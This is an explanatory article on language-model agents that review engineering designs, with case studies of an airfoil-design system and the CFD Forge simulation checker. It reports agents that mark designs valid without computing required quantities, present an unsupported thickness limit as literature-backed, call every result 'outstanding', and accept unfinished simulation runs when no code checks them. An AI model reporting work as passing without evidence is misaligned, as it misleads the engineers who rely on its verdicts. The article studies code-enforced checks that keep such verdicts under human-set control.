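# AI agents that review engineering designs: how human-set acceptance rules are applied and how the verdicts are checked

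## How an AI-run engineering design review works

In an engineering design review, qualified people examine a proposed design before anyone commits the money to build it. Research groups and at least one aerospace manufacturer now give parts of that work to language-model agents, which are language models that run software tools in a loop until they reach a goal. Typically, a designing agent proposes a shape, a simulation program computes how the shape would behave, and a reviewing agent judges the result against acceptance rules, the criteria a design must meet to count as valid. A human manager sets the goals and can overrule the judgement.

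### What a review is for

NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's rulebook for systems engineering, gives seven purposes for a technical review. Reviewers assess progress and technical risk, examine the design's trade-offs, look for weak or marginal points, recommend corrections and judge whether the work is ready for its next stage. They also leave a record so that people can find out years later why a decision was made. The technical team helps write the success criteria for each review, and the review isn't complete until a named Decision Authority signs a memo.

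At that point the product often doesn't exist yet, so reviewers can't test it physically and rely on calculation. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, write in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* that simulation contributes significantly to every modern aircraft programme throughout the design cycle. Certification, the legal approval to fly, still rests on physical testing, with some exceptions. European and US regulators have accepted fluid simulation as evidence that an antenna housing added to an already certified aircraft won't cause new vibration problems, and the nuclear industry commonly certifies by analysis because testing is so risky and expensive. For most aircraft parts, a physical test will eventually reveal a bad simulation, but by then the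 company may have spent a great deal on the design.

### The simulations

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) computes how air or water moves around or through an object. The equations of fluid motion have no exact solution for most real shapes, so the program divides the space into a mesh of small cells and solves an approximate version of the equations on it, usually by repeatedly correcting a first guess. The residual is the imbalance left in the equations, and engineers say a run has converged when the residuals are small and the answer has stopped changing.

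Much of the skill lies in the work before and after the run. Someone has to choose the geometry, the mesh, the treatment of turbulence and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the simulated region, such as how fast air enters and which surfaces are solid walls. The NPARC Alliance's *CFD Analysis Process*, a guide on a NASA website, lists performing the simulation as step seven of twelve. Steps ten and eleven are comparing the results and repeating the process to see how sensitive they are, and a hurried analyst is tempted to stop at this stage.

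Finite-element analysis does a similar job for solid parts. The University of Illinois describes the method as breaking a part into a mesh of small elements connected at points called nodes. The analysis usually calculates how far each bit of the part moves under load and how much stress it carries.

Both methods can be slow, and a design loop may involve trying hundreds of shapes, so engineers fit fast approximations, called surrogate models, to the output of a slower program. In *NeuralFoil*, Sharpe and Hansman (2025) describe a surrogate they built to predict the lift and drag of wing sections in place of an older program called XFoil. XFoil takes roughly a thousandth of the computation of a typical full fluid simulation, and NeuralFoil is between 8 and 1,000 times faster than XFoil at equal accuracy. NeuralFoil's drag predictions differ from XFoil's by 0.37% on average in simple cases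 and by 2.0% on a harder test set.

Those percentages measure how far NeuralFoil's results are from XFoil's, and a wind tunnel might give a different number from both. XFoil sometimes finds no solution for a difficult shape and returns unusable values or crashes, so its failures are easy to notice. NeuralFoil, the faster tool, always returns an answer, which makes a bad result harder to spot. Sharpe and Hansman designed it this way because an automatic optimiser can't work with a tool that keeps failing, and they included an estimate of how far each answer can be trusted. In an agent loop, that estimate only helps if some rule uses it.

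### The loop, and who decides at each step

This example follows the review of an ordinary part, a steel wall bracket for an outdoor air-conditioning unit. The numbers are invented, but the order of events is typical.

1. The manager makes a request in plain language: the lightest bracket that will safely carry a 40 kg unit. A person decides.

2. Someone turns the request into requirements. NASA asks for "unique, quantitative, and measurable" statements containing the word "shall", and wants each one to be clear, individually checkable and traceable to a higher goal. For the bracket, one might read: the stress shall nowhere exceed 125 megapascals, half the level at which this steel starts to bend permanently. In a conventional project an engineer writes that sentence. A language model may write it instead, as in the wing-section system that Kumar and Karniadakis (2025), in *Toward Autonomous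 Engineering Design*, describe. A limit that everyone later treats as the manager's own can therefore come from a model, unless the manager reads the draft and adopts it.

3. The designing agent proposes a bracket, or a batch of them, choosing thickness, width and the radius of the inner corner. The language model decides, often with help from a sampling routine that spreads the candidates over the permitted range.

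4. The simulation runs. Ordinary code does the arithmetic, but in many systems a language model has already chosen the mesh, the loads and the boundary conditions, and the answer depends heavily on those choices.

5. The acceptance rule meets the result. If the rule is a number, one line of code can compare 110 with 125 and will do it the same way every time. If the rule is that the bracket must be practical to manufacture, a language model or a person has to interpret it.

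6. The verdict follows: valid, invalid or inconclusive. Systems differ most at this step. Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CFD Forge*, compared fluid-simulation agents and found that most of them count an error-free run as a success or leave the judgement to a language model or a person, whereas their own system leaves it to fixed numerical checks.

7. The reviewing agent writes feedback, for instance that the inner corner carries too much stress and needs a larger radius. The language model decides what to recommend, and the manager can add comments.

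8. The designing agent revises the bracket and the loop returns to step 4. The language model decides how much of the feedback to follow.

9. The manager approves the design, sends it back, changes a requirement or stops the work. A person decides, and the decision can go against the verdict from step 6.

The first and last steps are the only ones that a person does in every version of this loop. Builders divide the steps in between differently, so two systems with the same diagram can differ a good deal in how much a language model decides on its own.

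Some of these systems handle parts much more complex than brackets. *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a written request for a compressor blade, screens candidate blades with a surrogate model, then runs full fluid and structural simulations as the final check. In *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a "chief engineer" agent coordinates specialist agents for aerodynamics, structures, noise and optimisation on a drone wing. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) applies an agent to a structural-analysis task at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components. Engineers supervise the agent and review its output.

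### Three questions behind one "valid"

If the reviewing agent marks the bracket valid, that could mean that the computer solved the equations accurately, that the equations describe a real bracket on a real wall, or that the stress is below 125 megapascals. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

Verification checks the accuracy of a computation. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from NAFEMS, an engineering-simulation association, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), divides it into two jobs. Code verification, done mainly by the developer, checks whether the software solves its equations correctly in general. Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in one particular run, and falls mainly to the user because a developer cannot vouch for a mesh that somebody else made.

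The standard check is to refine the mesh and see how the answer changes. If the first mesh gives a peak stress of 110 megapascals, for example, halving the cell size might give 128, and halving it again 137. The second change, 9, is half the first, 18. If that pattern continues, the remaining changes (4.5, 2.25 and so on) add up to another 9, and the stress approaches about 146. The first result would then be about a quarter too low, and nothing in its output would have shown the error. NAFEMS and ASME say that a missing mesh study is often the largest omission when human analysts do verification in solid mechanics.

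Validation checks whether the model matches the physical world, which requires experiments. The bracket model might treat the wall edge as perfectly rigid. That is easy to specify in mathematics, but NAFEMS and ASME point out that no laboratory can build a truly clamped edge. Or the model might include the unit's weight but leave out its fan's vibration. Refining the mesh won't fix either problem, because it only solves the same flawed model more precisely. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, a simulation program is validated only for the range of applications for which experimental data exist. This matters for agents in particular, because a designing agent searching for unusual shapes can leave that range without any error message.

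Checking requirement compliance means comparing a result with a limit. It's the easiest of the three to automate, which I'd guess is why it's also the easiest to mistake for the whole review.

 121 is below 125 whether the 121 came from a careful calculation or a careless one.

These terms can be confusing because engineers also use "verification" and "validation" for products, with different meanings. For NASA, product verification means showing that a product conforms to its requirements, and product validation means confirming that it does its intended job in its intended environment. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module on simulation credibility, warns that the simulation concepts are "distinctly different" from these. NASA's product validation also covers errors in the requirements themselves, which no simulation check will find. If the manager wrote 40 kg and the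 unit weighs 60 kg, the bracket can satisfy every written requirement and still be wrong for the unit.

Published success rates for simulation agents blur the same distinctions. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, observe that most benchmarks in the field check only whether the generated code runs. FoamBench, which they used, compares the computed flow with a reference solution and sets a maximum error. Several others count a case as solved once the run converges, so even the accuracy of the computation goes largely unchecked.

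### False acceptance and false rejection

A verdict can be wrong in two directions. False acceptance means a verdict of valid on something that the review should have refused. For example, the bracket's computed stress on the coarse mesh is 110 megapascals, which passes the limit of 125, but the true stress is about 146. The bracket probably won't fail immediately, since the steel yields at 250, but nobody knows that it lacks the safety margin the manager asked for.

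A false rejection is a verdict of invalid on something the review should have accepted. For example, a thicker bracket might have a real peak stress of 90 megapascals. If the agent fixes the model rigidly at the edge of a bolt hole, the simulation can produce a spike of 180 megapascals in a single cell there, which a real bolt and washer would spread out. The rule applies to the highest stress anywhere in the model, so the verdict is invalid. An experienced analyst would probably recognise the spike as an artefact. An agent that doesn't will add steel to a bracket that was already strong enough. The manager, who asked for the lightest bracket, then gets a heavier one, and the review record shows no problem.

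False acceptance is usually more dangerous than false rejection, because a rejected design gets another look while an accepted one moves on towards manufacture. A reviewer could avoid false acceptances by rejecting every design, so a false-acceptance rate means little without the false-rejection rate. When the evidence can't settle the matter, the reviewer can return a verdict of "inconclusive", which leads to another simulation or takes some of an engineer's time.

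It also matters whether the verdict applies to the design or to the simulation result. A simulation of the thicker bracket on the same coarse mesh, but without the faulty bolt hole, might give a stress of 70 instead of 90. Accepting the bracket is correct because both numbers are well under 125, but accepting 70 as an accurate stress is a false acceptance. It will do harm if a designing agent then uses that number to decide how much steel it can remove.

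## Applying a manager's rule of thumb: the airfoil review

Kumar and Karniadakis's system for designing airfoils (wing sections), built at Brown University and first posted in November 2025, handles a problem small enough that a reader can follow each verdict. The manager asks for an airfoil with the highest possible ratio of lift to drag at Mach 0.6, or 60% of the speed of sound. A designing agent running on OpenAI's gpt-4o proposes shapes. A reviewing agent running on Google's gemini-2.5-flash turns the request into requirements and judges the shapes against them.

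The study is a single demonstration. It reports no error rates or repeated runs, and it leaves full fluid simulation of the final shape to future work. It can therefore show how a rule works in a review, but not how often such reviews go wrong. Both models are well behind those available in late 2026. A newer model might avoid some of the mistakes below, though several come from how the loop is arranged and which data the reviewer receives.

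### Lift, drag and the shape of a wing

A wing section is the outline of a cut through a wing from front to back. The chord is the straight line from the section's front edge to its back edge, and engineers give the other dimensions as percentages of its length. Thickness is the greatest distance between the upper and lower surfaces, and camber is how far the section's centre line bows above the chord. NACA, NASA's predecessor, created a family of sections whose four-digit names give these dimensions. For example, a NACA 5412 is 12% thick and has 5% camber, which peaks four tenths of the way back.

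The lift coefficient lets engineers compare sections regardless of their size and speed. It is

C_l = L / (½ρV²S),

where L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, V the speed and S the wing area. The drag coefficient, C_d, has the same form with drag in place of lift. Dividing one by the other gives the lift-to-drag ratio, so a section with a ratio of 100 produces 100 newtons of lift for each newton of drag.

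The manager also fixed the angle of attack, the tilt of the chord against the oncoming air, at zero. A symmetrical section produces no lift at that angle, so all the lift in this study comes from camber. In thin-airfoil theory, a textbook approximation that ignores thickness and friction, the lift coefficient at zero angle is proportional to the camber. The multiplier is about 11.4 if the camber peaks 40% of the way back along the chord, 12.6 at 50% and 16.4 at 69%. The NACA 5412 has 5% camber peaking at 40%, so its predicted lift coefficient is 11.4 × 0.05, or 0.57.

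### The reviewer writes its own requirements

Before the design work starts, a third agent reads 50 articles and reports on NACA airfoils, dating from the 1940s to the 2010s. It extracts pairs of concepts, with a sentence or two on how each pair is related, and joins them into a network called a knowledge graph. The reviewing agent gets a broad graph of about 700 concepts, and the designing agent gets a narrower one of about 50. Before the reviewing agent writes anything, the software adds the most relevant entries from its graph to its prompt.

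The reviewing agent turned the manager's two-sentence request and this graph into a page of requirements. It set hard limits on camber (0% to 9%) and thickness (6% to 20%). The softer requirements are that the section should be practical to manufacture, tolerate small changes in flying conditions, and "aim to have" a critical Mach number above 0.6. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, and the critical Mach number is the lowest flight speed at which some of that air reaches the speed of sound. Above that speed, shock waves can form and drag eventually rises steeply.

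The hard limits have mixed origins, although they look like engineering knowledge. When Kumar and Karniadakis had the agent cite its graph, it cited, for thickness, a statement that excessive drag limits sections to a thickness ratio below about 0.20. That statement supports the 20% maximum but is irrelevant to the 6% minimum. A minimum is reasonable because very thin wings are weak and hard to build. But the agent's stated reason was to manage drag, and it later said that thin sections can have low drag.

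The agents gave the unsupported number more authority as the work went on. When the reviewing agent later judged a section 4.59% thick, it took the 6% minimum to imply that thinner sections might be a problem at Mach 0.6. The designing agent listed "Thickness should be within 6% to 20%" under the heading of references to its knowledge source. A manager reading that line would reasonably assume that the figure came from the NACA literature.

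The 9% camber limit seems to exist only because the requirement defines camber as the first digit of the section's name, and a single digit can't go above 9.

### From 100 designs to ten

The designing agent generated 100 sections with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads samples evenly over each variable's range. It estimated their lift and drag with NeuralFoil, the fast surrogate model. A short Python function then removed every section with a lift coefficient below 0.5 and passed the top ten to the reviewing agent.

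The permitted ranges for the samples were wider than the hard limits, with thickness from 1% to 40% and camber up to 9.5%. If the samples were spread evenly, only about 36 of the 100 sections would have had an allowable thickness, and roughly two thirds would have broken at least one hard limit, regardless of their lift. The filter didn't check these limits. Kumar and Karniadakis note that thin sections rose to the top of the list because of their high lift, and that the reviewing agent then refused some of them as too hard to manufacture. Some of the ten places in the review therefore went to sections that could not pass, while thicker ones that might have passed stayed further down the list.

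A better filter would also have compared thickness and camber with their limits. This would have taken two more lines of code and left more of the language model's time for questions that code can't answer.

### Three verdicts

The study prints the reviewing agent's feedback on three of the ten sections.

| Design | Camber | Camber peaks at | Thickness | Lift coefficient | Drag coefficient | Lift-to-drag ratio | Verdict |
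|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-22 | 8.0% | 69% of chord | 11.3% | 1.244 | 0.00508 | 244.88 | Valid |
| ID-36 | 9.2% | 66% of chord | 6.7% | 1.42 | 0.0043 | 330.79 | Invalid |
| ID-78 | 7.62% | 77% of chord | 4.59% | 1.14 | 0.0085 | 134.45 | Invalid |

ID-78 is the easy case. Its lift coefficient is more than twice what the lift rule requires, but it is too thin, and the reviewing agent told the designing agent to aim for a thickness of 6–8%. The reviewing agent also looked at a plot of the airfoil, as it did for every design, but the plot added very little here. A vision tool described it as two curves that probably represented an airfoil, and the agent inferred the rest from numbers it already had.

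ID-36 had the best ratio of the three, but it failed because its camber was 9.2% and the limit was 9%. Under the requirements, a design must also "strictly adhere" to the four-digit family, whose members have whole-number percentages of camber. ID-22, with 8.015% camber peaking at 69.065% of the chord, doesn't strictly belong to that family either. The reviewing agent accepted it as a well-formed member anyway, which makes sense only if the numbers are rounded, and rounding would have brought ID-36 down to 9%, within the limit. The two verdicts therefore rest on different readings of the same document. The mistake did little harm, because the designing agent got feedback on exactly how to fix the problem.

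The advice attached to the verdicts was less reliable than the comparisons. The reviewing agent suggested moving the camber of both ID-22 and ID-36 forward, to 40–50% of the chord, because this "can increase lift". Thin-airfoil theory predicts that it reduces lift at zero angle of attack, and the study's own results show the same. The designing agent followed the advice and produced a section with 9% camber at 50% of the chord and 12% thickness. This section had more camber than ID-22 and was about as thick, yet its lift coefficient was lower (1.135 against 1.244), and its lift-to-drag ratio fell to 206.24. Neither agent mentioned the drop. In the next revision the designing agent moved the camber forward again, to 40%, for the same stated reason, although just below that it also wrote that a camber position further back improves performance.

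### What the lift rule does

The requirements document doesn't include the rule that a lift coefficient below 0.5 disqualifies an airfoil. Kumar and Karniadakis describe the rule as a guideline that reflects the minimum lift for stable flight. The reviewing agent's reasoning includes the step "Is Cl < 0.5? If yes, invalid", so someone presumably wrote the rule into the agent's instructions.

This second check can't reject any of the ten filtered sections, because the filter has already removed every section below 0.5 and the reviewing agent uses the same numbers. ID-78 was therefore certain to pass the rule of thumb, but a reader of the review record could easily count the agent's note that it passed as a second, independent check.

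The rule matters for the revised designs because the study describes no code filter at that stage. It is enforced only if the reviewing agent recalls and applies it. After the manager narrowed the camber to 1–6%, the designing agent proposed a NACA 5412, with a lift coefficient of 0.582. A section with 4% camber would also have been within that range. Since lift is proportional to camber, its lift coefficient would have been about 0.47, and the rule would have excluded it.

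The agent did remember the rule, but its wording is a little worrying. It wrote that the lift coefficient was above 0.5, "making the design valid by the rule of thumb". The rule only disqualifies designs with low lift, so a design with enough lift could still be invalid for other reasons. The agent had also checked the geometric limits, so its verdict didn't depend on this mistake. But if a system stores such sentences and feeds them back to its agents, they could end up applying a different rule from the one the manager set.

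The 0.5 threshold is rough. An aircraft can gain lift by raising its nose, but the manager's request fixes the angle of attack at zero, so the rule amounts to a minimum camber of roughly 4.4% for sections whose camber peaks at 40% of the chord and 3% for those that peak at 69%. It would reject every symmetrical section, though aerobatic aircraft fly well on them. That error is tolerable in a rule of thumb meant to shorten a list of 100 candidates, as long as people remember that purpose. A hard limit deserves more respect only if there is a good reason for it, and the 6% and 9% limits in this study had about as little justification as the 0.5 threshold.

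### Requirements that nobody measured

The critical Mach number is a different problem, because the requirement was sensible but no one computed the number. The reviewing agent marked ID-22 valid and added that assessing the critical Mach number "would provide deeper insights". It recommended the same analysis for ID-36. It called the check "critical" in its review of the first revised section and "crucial" in its review of the NACA 5412, and it marked both designs valid too. The language became more urgent with each round, but none of these reviews contains a value.

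The reasoning that Kumar and Karniadakis print for ID-78 shows how the agent dealt with missing evidence. The agent noted "no direct data" for four of the six softer requirements: critical Mach number, airflow close to the surface, pressure distribution and robustness to changed conditions. It assumed that the design met a fifth, compatibility with standard analysis tools. It then filled some of the gaps by inference, reasoning that a high lift-to-drag ratio suggests a good pressure distribution and that low drag suggests well-behaved airflow near the surface. Both inferences are plausible, but they use the design's score as evidence that it meets its other requirements, so an airfoil with a falsely high score would pass those requirements too.

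In the agent's defense, the document says that the section "should aim" for a critical Mach number above 0.6, which is weaker than the "shall" that NASA asks for in a requirement. Early design work also leaves many checks for later, so it would be unreasonable to reject every candidate until all the checks are finished. But the agent had only two labels, valid and invalid. Without an "inconclusive" label, a section that had met the requirement looked the same as one that nobody had checked.

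The check would also have taken little effort. AeroSandbox, the software the designing agent was already using, runs NeuralFoil and adds corrections for high speed. Sharpe and Hansman show that it can estimate the critical Mach number from the predicted speed of the air over the surface. In their test on one well-known transonic section, it gave about 0.67, compared with 0.714 from the most trusted of the comparison programs. The estimate is low, which makes it cautious, and the error is small enough for a first screening against 0.6. In NeuralFoil's online documentation, Sharpe puts the usual error at about 0.01.

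### Whether the numbers could support the verdicts

All of these verdicts depend on NeuralFoil's estimates, and two features of the task make those estimates less certain. One is the unusual amount of camber. When Sharpe and Hansman tested NeuralFoil on NACA four-digit sections, the camber went no higher than 6% and always peaked at 40% of the chord. ID-22, ID-36 and ID-78 all lie well outside that range. NeuralFoil's 0.37% average error in drag comes from that easier test, so it isn't a fair guide to these designs. The estimates may still be accurate, because the training data came from blends and distortions of 2,174 airfoils and included sections with much higher lift.

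The confidence score that comes with each NeuralFoil estimate is a partial answer. It reflects whether the older program, XFoil, would probably have found a solution, and it falls as a shape moves away from the training data. The reviewing agent's notes on ID-78 don't list this score among the data it received. They list only lift, drag, the section's tendency to pitch up or down, and three measurements of shape.

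Speed is the bigger difficulty. Sharpe and Hansman trained the neural network entirely on calculations at Mach 0, where air behaves as if it can't be compressed, and a separate formula adjusts the results for higher speeds. The Mach number isn't an input to the network, so the network's confidence score doesn't account for it either. At Mach 0.6, the simplest version of the formula divides the lift by √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, which raises it by 25%. NeuralFoil doesn't adjust the drag below the critical Mach number, so the lift-to-drag ratio also rises by 25%.

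AeroSandbox applies this adjustment only if the user supplies a Mach number. Otherwise its source code assumes zero, and NeuralFoil on its own doesn't offer the adjustment. Kumar and Karniadakis don't report which setting they used, but their results suggest it may have been zero. For the NACA 5412, thin-airfoil theory predicts a lift coefficient of 0.57 at Mach 0 and 0.71 at Mach 0.6, and they report 0.582. For the first revised section, the predictions are 1.13 and 1.41, and they report 1.135. Friction also reduces lift, so the match isn't proof, but if the setting was Mach 0.6, friction would have to remove nearly a fifth of the lift from a very ordinary section to explain the first result.

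If the Mach setting was zero, the filter applied its rule to the wrong quantity. A section with a lift coefficient of 0.45 at Mach 0 would have about 0.56 at Mach 0.6, so throwing it out would be a false rejection. The reviewing agent could not have detected this. It described the data in its notes as "provided for these conditions", meaning Mach 0.6, and repeated this in its feedback on ID-22 and ID-36.

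ID-22 probably also fails the requirement that nobody checked. According to the formula Sharpe and Hansman use, at a flight speed of Mach 0.6 the air becomes supersonic wherever the suction on the surface exceeds about 1.29, in the same units as the lift coefficient. The lift coefficient is roughly the average pressure difference between the lower and upper surfaces, which for ID-22 is 1.24. Some of that comes from extra pressure underneath, but the suction on top fades towards the back edge, so its peak must be well above its average. If 1.24 is the Mach 0 figure, the lift coefficient at Mach 0.6 would be about 1.55, and the requirement would be almost impossible to meet. A proper calculation could overturn this rough estimate, but the estimate is reason enough not to label ID-22 "valid".

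A ratio above 200 is plausible for a wing section on its own, which has no fuselage, tail or wing tips to add drag, but it depends on a strong assumption that the air flows smoothly over the surface and causes very little friction. Under the manager's conditions, a flat plate of the same length with turbulent air on both sides would have a drag coefficient of nearly 0.007. NeuralFoil predicts about 0.005 for ID-22 and 0.004 for ID-36, and drag that low requires smooth flow over much of the section. By default, AeroSandbox assumes a calm airstream and a surface without rivets or other bumps that would disturb the flow. On a real wing, a layer of dead insects could remove much of the advantage.

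The study gives another reason to question the ratio of 331 reported for ID-36, one of 100 more or less random samples. At the end, an optimiser that was free to reshape the whole outline raised the chosen design's ratio from about 132 to 184. The manager had steered the work towards less camber by then, which explains part of the gap, but an experienced engineer would want to see ID-36 in a second program before believing the result. The reviewing agent had no such benchmark. In its published feedback on five sections, it described every ratio, from 100.71 to 330.79, as "outstanding".

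## Giving the verdict to fixed checks instead of the language model

In the airfoil study, a language model gave the verdicts, and it marked designs valid although nobody had calculated their critical Mach number. In CFD Forge, which Oza and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in October 2026, ordinary code compares the measurements with limits that people set in advance, and only this code can accept a result. A language model still interprets the request, studies the results and proposes the next step.

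CFD Forge runs its simulations in OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid-simulation program, and uses gemini-3.5-flash-lite, a small and fast Google model. Its verdicts apply to simulation results, not designs, so a simulation of a poor nozzle design can still pass.

### What an acceptance contract contains

Oza and colleagues group simulations into families and write an acceptance contract for each family. The contract contains a fixed set of numerical checks that ordinary code runs on every result. It also sets the physical model, the permitted range of shapes and speeds, and the corrections that the language model may request.

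One family covers nozzles that narrow and then widen, which accelerate gas past the speed of sound. Its contract has 20 checks. Some are basic, such as whether the mesh is valid, the program finished, and pressure and temperature are positive everywhere. Others come from the nozzle's physics. The gas should move at about the speed of sound (Mach 0.9 to 1.1) at the narrowest point and faster than sound at the exit. Over the last two milliseconds of simulated time, the mass flow must balance to within 0.1% and the monitored quantities must drift by less than 0.2%.

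The other family is a supersonic channel whose floor rises in a sudden step. A shock front forms ahead of the step and may still be moving when the simulation ends. Gas then piles up behind the front, and less flows out of the channel than into it. The nozzle's balance rule would reject a perfectly good simulation of this flow, so the step contract counts the stored gas as well:

r = (M₂ − M₁)/Δt + Φ,

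where M₁ and M₂ are the mass of gas in the channel at two successive moments, Δt is the time between them, and Φ is the net rate at which gas leaves. If 100 units flow in per second and 84 flow out, Φ is −16. The mass inside should then grow by 16 units per second, which makes r zero. Those are the proportions at the end of one accepted run. The contract requires r to stay below a millionth of the flow rate, and in that run it never exceeded 6 parts in 100 billion.

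This test detects gas that appears or disappears without explanation, but a simulation can pass it even if its mesh is far too coarse.

### From request to verdict

One session in the step family shows the whole sequence. The user asked in plain English for a channel with Mach 2 flow and a step one fifth as high as the channel, gave the step's position, and asked whether the result would pass validation.

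The language model first turned this into a form, filling in the speed, height and position and leaving every other field empty. Code then filled the empty fields with the family's defaults and labelled each value as user-stated or default. Such labels would have helped in the airfoil study, where the 6% minimum thickness was unsupported.

Next, code checked the request's scope by comparing the completed form with the range that the contract covers. The request passed all 14 tests. Code then built a mesh of 16,128 cells, copied in the family's numerical settings unchanged, and ran the simulation, which took 102 seconds on a laptop.

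After the run, code measured the results, applied 17 hard checks and collected everything into a package of evidence for the language model. The package leaves out any comparison with theory or a reference result, so the model has to diagnose the run from the run's own behaviour. In this family, the package does include the outcome of each check.

The model returned a diagnosis, the evidence for it, and one action from a closed list. For the step family, the list had nine entries: accept, keep running, extend the end time, take smaller time steps, refine the mesh, rebuild the case, ask for clarification, reject an unsupported request, or stop safely. The model couldn't freely rewrite the simulation files. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes what can happen without that limit. During development, an agent for simulating underground carbon dioxide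 storage regenerated a whole input file to get rid of some warnings. This deleted the instruction that drove the simulation, which then exited without computing a single time step.

In the CFD Forge session, the model proposed accepting the result, and two separate pieces of code then checked the proposal. The action validator checks whether the proposed action makes sense given the evidence and the number of rounds left, out of a maximum of four. The scientific validator checks whether the result meets the contract, and its verdict is binding. Both checks passed in this session.

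Finally, the model wrote a summary for the user. It copied the measured values correctly but attached seconds, pascals and kelvins to quantities that have no units, and it added an irrelevant sentence about nozzles. These errors could not affect the verdict, because the code had already issued it, but they would misinform a manager who read only the summary.

### The four verdicts

CFD Forge has four possible decisions, and the code computes all of them.

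- ACCEPT means that every check in the contract passes and that the contract contains every criterion the request depends on.
- CORRECT_AND_RERUN means that the solution is healthy but incomplete, for example because the flow hasn't settled, and that the validator has approved a correction. It isn't a final verdict.
- REJECT means that the solution breaks a criterion for some reason other than being unfinished, or that the request lies outside the contract's range. It also applies to a flow that still hasn't settled when no permitted correction is left.
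- INCONCLUSIVE means that the evidence can't settle the question. A criterion may be missing from the contract, the validator may have refused a correction that the run needed, or the measurements may be insufficient or strange.

Two runs show the difference between the second and third of these. A nozzle run that stopped after one millisecond failed three of its 20 checks, with a mass imbalance of 1.35% against the limit of 0.1%, although its exit values already agreed well with theory. The model proposed to continue, the validator approved, and at six milliseconds the run passed every check. In a Mach 3 run with a taller step, the shock moved so far upstream that the code couldn't measure a front. The model proposed to stop, and the verdict was REJECT.

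The action validator refused three of the model's 28 recorded proposals across 19 sessions. Two of the refusals were about running time. In one, the model proposed continuing a run that had already reached its end time, which requires a different action. In the other, it proposed an extension after its rounds had run out.

### A mesh study without a tolerance

The third refusal involved a user who asked for a Mach 3 simulation of the step and wanted to know whether the answer depended on the mesh. The first run used 4,032 cells. The model then proposed a finer mesh, the validator approved it, and the second run used 16,128 cells. Both runs passed their hard checks, so the model proposed ACCEPT.

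The validator gave no pass or fail verdict, and the session ended as INCONCLUSIVE. The checks showed that each solution was sound on its own, but they didn't show that the answer had stopped changing from one mesh to the next. Nobody had set a limit on how much change was acceptable in this family, so the contract had none to apply.

INCONCLUSIVE was the correct verdict, and the airfoil system had no label for it, but it left the user without an answer. Other mesh comparisons have used a numerical tolerance. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) flags any quantity that changes by more than 5% between two meshes and sends it for closer study. For the nozzle, Oza and colleagues themselves required changes below 0.5% between the two finest meshes of a preparatory study. Neither tolerance would necessarily suit a moving shock. Someone who knows what the result is for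 has to choose the tolerance, and until they do, more computing won't change the verdict from INCONCLUSIVE to ACCEPT.

### Comparing four ways of deciding

The sessions show that the arrangement works as intended, but not whether it prevents errors. To test that, Oza and colleagues gave 36 recorded simulation states to four controllers.

Sixteen of the states came from the project's archive: nine from the step, six from the nozzle and one from a study of turbulent flow around a cube. Another 18 were planted faults, each altering one measurement in the record of an accepted Mach 2 run, for instance by marking the solver as unfinished or adding a flow of gas through a solid wall. The last two reproduced old bugs in the checks that had made healthy runs look like failures.

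The first controller used no language model, only a fixed rule that looked up an action based on which checks had failed. The second was CFD Forge as built. In the third, the same model received the same evidence, including the check results, but no code could overrule its proposed verdict. In the fourth, the model judged alone, using most of the measurements and a one-sentence description of the flow, without the pass or fail results.

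The table gives the number of correct decisions. The model gave up to five answers for each archived state and each bug, and up to three for each planted fault.

| Controller | Archived states | Planted faults | Bugs in the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no model | 16 of 16 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| CFD Forge | 79 of 79 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Model with check results, enforcement off | 74 of 79 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
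| Model alone | 72 of 79 | 3 of 53 | 5 of 10 |

The model alone accepted 50 of the 53 faulty records. It could not have detected five of the faults, which changed only measurements it never received. But 13 were detectable from the evidence it had, and it accepted 12 of them in all three repeats, including the record that listed the solver as not completed. The model usually reasoned that the run had reached its planned end time, and it rejected a record only when there was an explicit fatal-error flag.

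It did much better on the archived states, where all seven of its errors were false acceptances. Five were on the tall step with no measurable front, and two were on a flawed nozzle run that it judged inconsistently across repeats. About half of its 79 answers concerned states it should have refused, and it wrongly accepted roughly one in six of those. That is a bad rate for a reviewer, but it is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the result on the planted faults.

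When the same model saw the results of the checks, it made no false acceptances in 93 decisions on states it should have refused, even with enforcement switched off. Its five errors on the archived states were all on the tall step, where its proposal to stop safely counted as INCONCLUSIVE instead of REJECT.

### How much the comparison proves

The check results may not explain the whole difference, because the model working alone also had different instructions, a different answer format and a different set of verdicts to choose from. It also had to reach the contract's verdict without being told what the contract required. That may explain some of the subtler misses, but it doesn't excuse accepting an unfinished run. A more informative test would give the model the contract's limits and the raw measurements and leave it to compare them, which none of the four controllers did.

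The perfect scores in the first two rows were almost guaranteed for the archived states, because the correct answer was defined as the contract's decision and both controllers get their verdict from the contract's own code. The fixed rule also proposed the same action as the model on every archived state, so the model's contribution must lie in other work, such as interpreting requests and setting up new cases. The model may also help with repairs. On eight of the 18 planted faults, it proposed a specific correction at least once where the rule would have stopped, but nobody ran those corrections to see if they worked.

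The planted faults also came from a single flow family, and the contract already covered every kind of fault planted, so the experiment couldn't show how CFD Forge handles unanticipated faults.

It also did not test enforcement. No model proposed accepting a result after seeing a failed check, so the code never had to block such a proposal. The only recorded refusal of an ACCEPT in the sessions was in the mesh study, where no check had failed. Enforcement is still a sensible precaution, since it takes almost no extra work once the checks exist and a different model might behave worse. There is no evidence yet of how often it would be needed.

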